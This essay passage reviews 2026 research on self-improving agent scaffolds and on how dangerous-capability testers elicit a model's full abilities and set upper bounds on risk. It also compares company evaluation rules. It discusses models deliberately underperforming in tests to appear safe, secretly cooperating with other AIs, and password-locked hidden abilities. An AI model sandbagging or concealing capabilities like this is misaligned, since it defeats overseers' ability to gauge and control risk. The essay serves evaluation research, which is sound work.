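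In the original system, people had written the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agent rewrite that procedure as well. While working on paper reviewing and robot training, their agents added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked. The team then gave these agents an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the agents from rewriting their improvement procedures any further and measured how much each procedure could raise the score in 50 rounds:

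| What came from the earlier runs | Typical gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The part that does tasks | 10 points |
| The part that makes improvements | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

The underlying model was frozen throughout, so the agent's skill at making improvements depended on more than the weights. But part of the gain was trivial. The starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, and the unimproved procedure usually failed to fix even that.

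Another result from the same experiments supports the idea of a ceiling. When the agents could keep rewriting everything for 200 rounds, those that started from scratch reached 61% and those that started with the earlier improvements reached 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier improvements made progress much faster, but there is no good evidence that they raised the level at which it stopped. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown unbounded improvement.

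*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes the information a model gets when it edits an agent. Earlier systems showed the model one failure. The new method can also show it one agent's results on two tasks, or two agents' results on the same task, which makes it easier to work out what went wrong. The paper compares this method with the older Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 Polyglot tasks, using a frozen Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Both methods started at 50.8% and used the same number of tests and edits, but the older one reached 77.9% and the new one 93.2%. The older result was therefore at least 15 points below the model's ceiling on these tasks.

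The evolved scaffold then scored 96.9% on all 225 Polyglot tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu, Liu and colleagues could do only a few runs, and they note that the models may have seen some of these public tasks in training. They also say that better evidence helps only if the model can use it to diagnose failures, which is the kind of limit the defender has in mind.

On some tasks, rewriting the scaffold does not improve performance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA, another agent that edits its own code, scored about 76% on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, no better than the bare model. Better file editing is unlikely to help with such questions, and the agent may have little to test as it works.

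A direct test of the ceiling would hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed such a test but haven't run it. The agent would start with no tools, then be allowed to run tests, then search code, and finally write tools and keep them for later rounds. At each level, researchers would measure coverage, the number of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If coverage rose with each level, the scaffold would be extending what the model can reach within that budget. If it stayed flat, the forecast of a ceiling would be much more plausible, at least for those tasks.

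### When elicitation can bound risk

People who test models for dangerous abilities have to do so before this dispute is settled, but they don't need to know whether an ability was already there. Redwood Research's post on elicitation defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model's performance could be in a particular deployment. Testers take the place of malicious users, who may build scaffolds or fine-tune the model. Because the model may do worse in tests than in real use, they test a version that tries its best.

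Prompting can be enough if the tester can rule out reasons for the model to underperform. The model might refuse harmful tasks, copy the habits of mediocre humans, or deliberately do badly to appear safe. Training it to help with everything should remove a general reluctance, which would show up on many tasks, but may not remove deliberate failure on a few important ones. The tester then needs separate evidence that such failure is unlikely, for example that the model can't work out this strategy or that its scores follow the trend from earlier models.

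A tester can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. For this to give an upper bound on what the model can do, a model that underperforms in testing must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and there must be enough training to remove the behaviour. Suppose a tester has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AIs, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects it. Fine-tuning also fails if people can't tell the model's best work from mediocre work. Experiments on password-locked models can show whether a method recovers a hidden ability, but only an ability that researchers already know about.

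Even a good bound applies only to a fixed deployment. According to Redwood Research, 100 full-time contractors could plausibly outdo the lone terrorists they stand in for, since both can use the same published scaffolds. It adds that no team can stand in for the whole research community. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as scaffolds improve and respond to what it finds. Before releasing the weights, it would have to forecast those improvements.

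Testers therefore need to know what users could build within a stated budget. Suppose a model will help with one kind of cyberattack only if the prompt contains a password that nobody is likely to guess, and succeeds at another kind only inside a scaffold that costs $5,000 to build. The first ability is latent on most views, while the second may not be latent on any strict view. But for a tester worried about criminals with $10,000 and no access to the weights, the attack that needs the scaffold is the greater danger.

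The budget has to include what other people have already built. Finding the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent took two weeks of automated search, but anyone who downloads it can skip the search and may get better results by running it with a newer model. How hard it is to check results also matters. A loop can test computer code thousands of times overnight, whereas testing a new chemical may require a laboratory.

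### What current evaluation rules require

Company rules mostly define adequate elicitation by the tools that testers use or the systems that people are likely to build. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote two examples. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out protocols for severe risks from advanced models, aims to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model", with suitable scaffolding and computation. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for "the best presently-available scaffolds" and treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google's wording is closer to what a tester needs, because today's best scaffold may soon be out of date.

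A fixed safety margin could account for better scaffolds in future, but nobody knows how large to make it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that Anthropic replaced its fixed margin with a requirement about outcomes, on the grounds that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes regular sections on risk reports and their external review.

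The timing of tests is a bigger weakness. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that companies mostly reassess a model after further training. Their examples are Google, which reassesses at the end of a post-training run, and Anthropic, which does so after a fourfold rise in effective computation or six months of accumulated improvements. A new public scaffold could double a model's score without triggering either company's rule. OpenAI's framework also covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls in a 2025 framework document for state-of-the-art elicitation and for evaluations at set points during both development and deployment.

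Inspect, the open-source testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a related problem. It can run agents that write their own tools during a task, and it records the scaffold the tester supplied. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that its basic unit of measurement, the task, doesn't capture whether the agent extended that scaffold.

None of the clauses quoted here gives a budget in money, time or staff. A bound with a stated budget would be easier to check. For example, a company might state that five engineers with $50,000, three months and every public scaffold could not get its model to complete a certain attack more than once in 100 attempts. Another team could test this claim with different search methods. A better public scaffold would be a reason to repeat the test, even if the weights hadn't changed.
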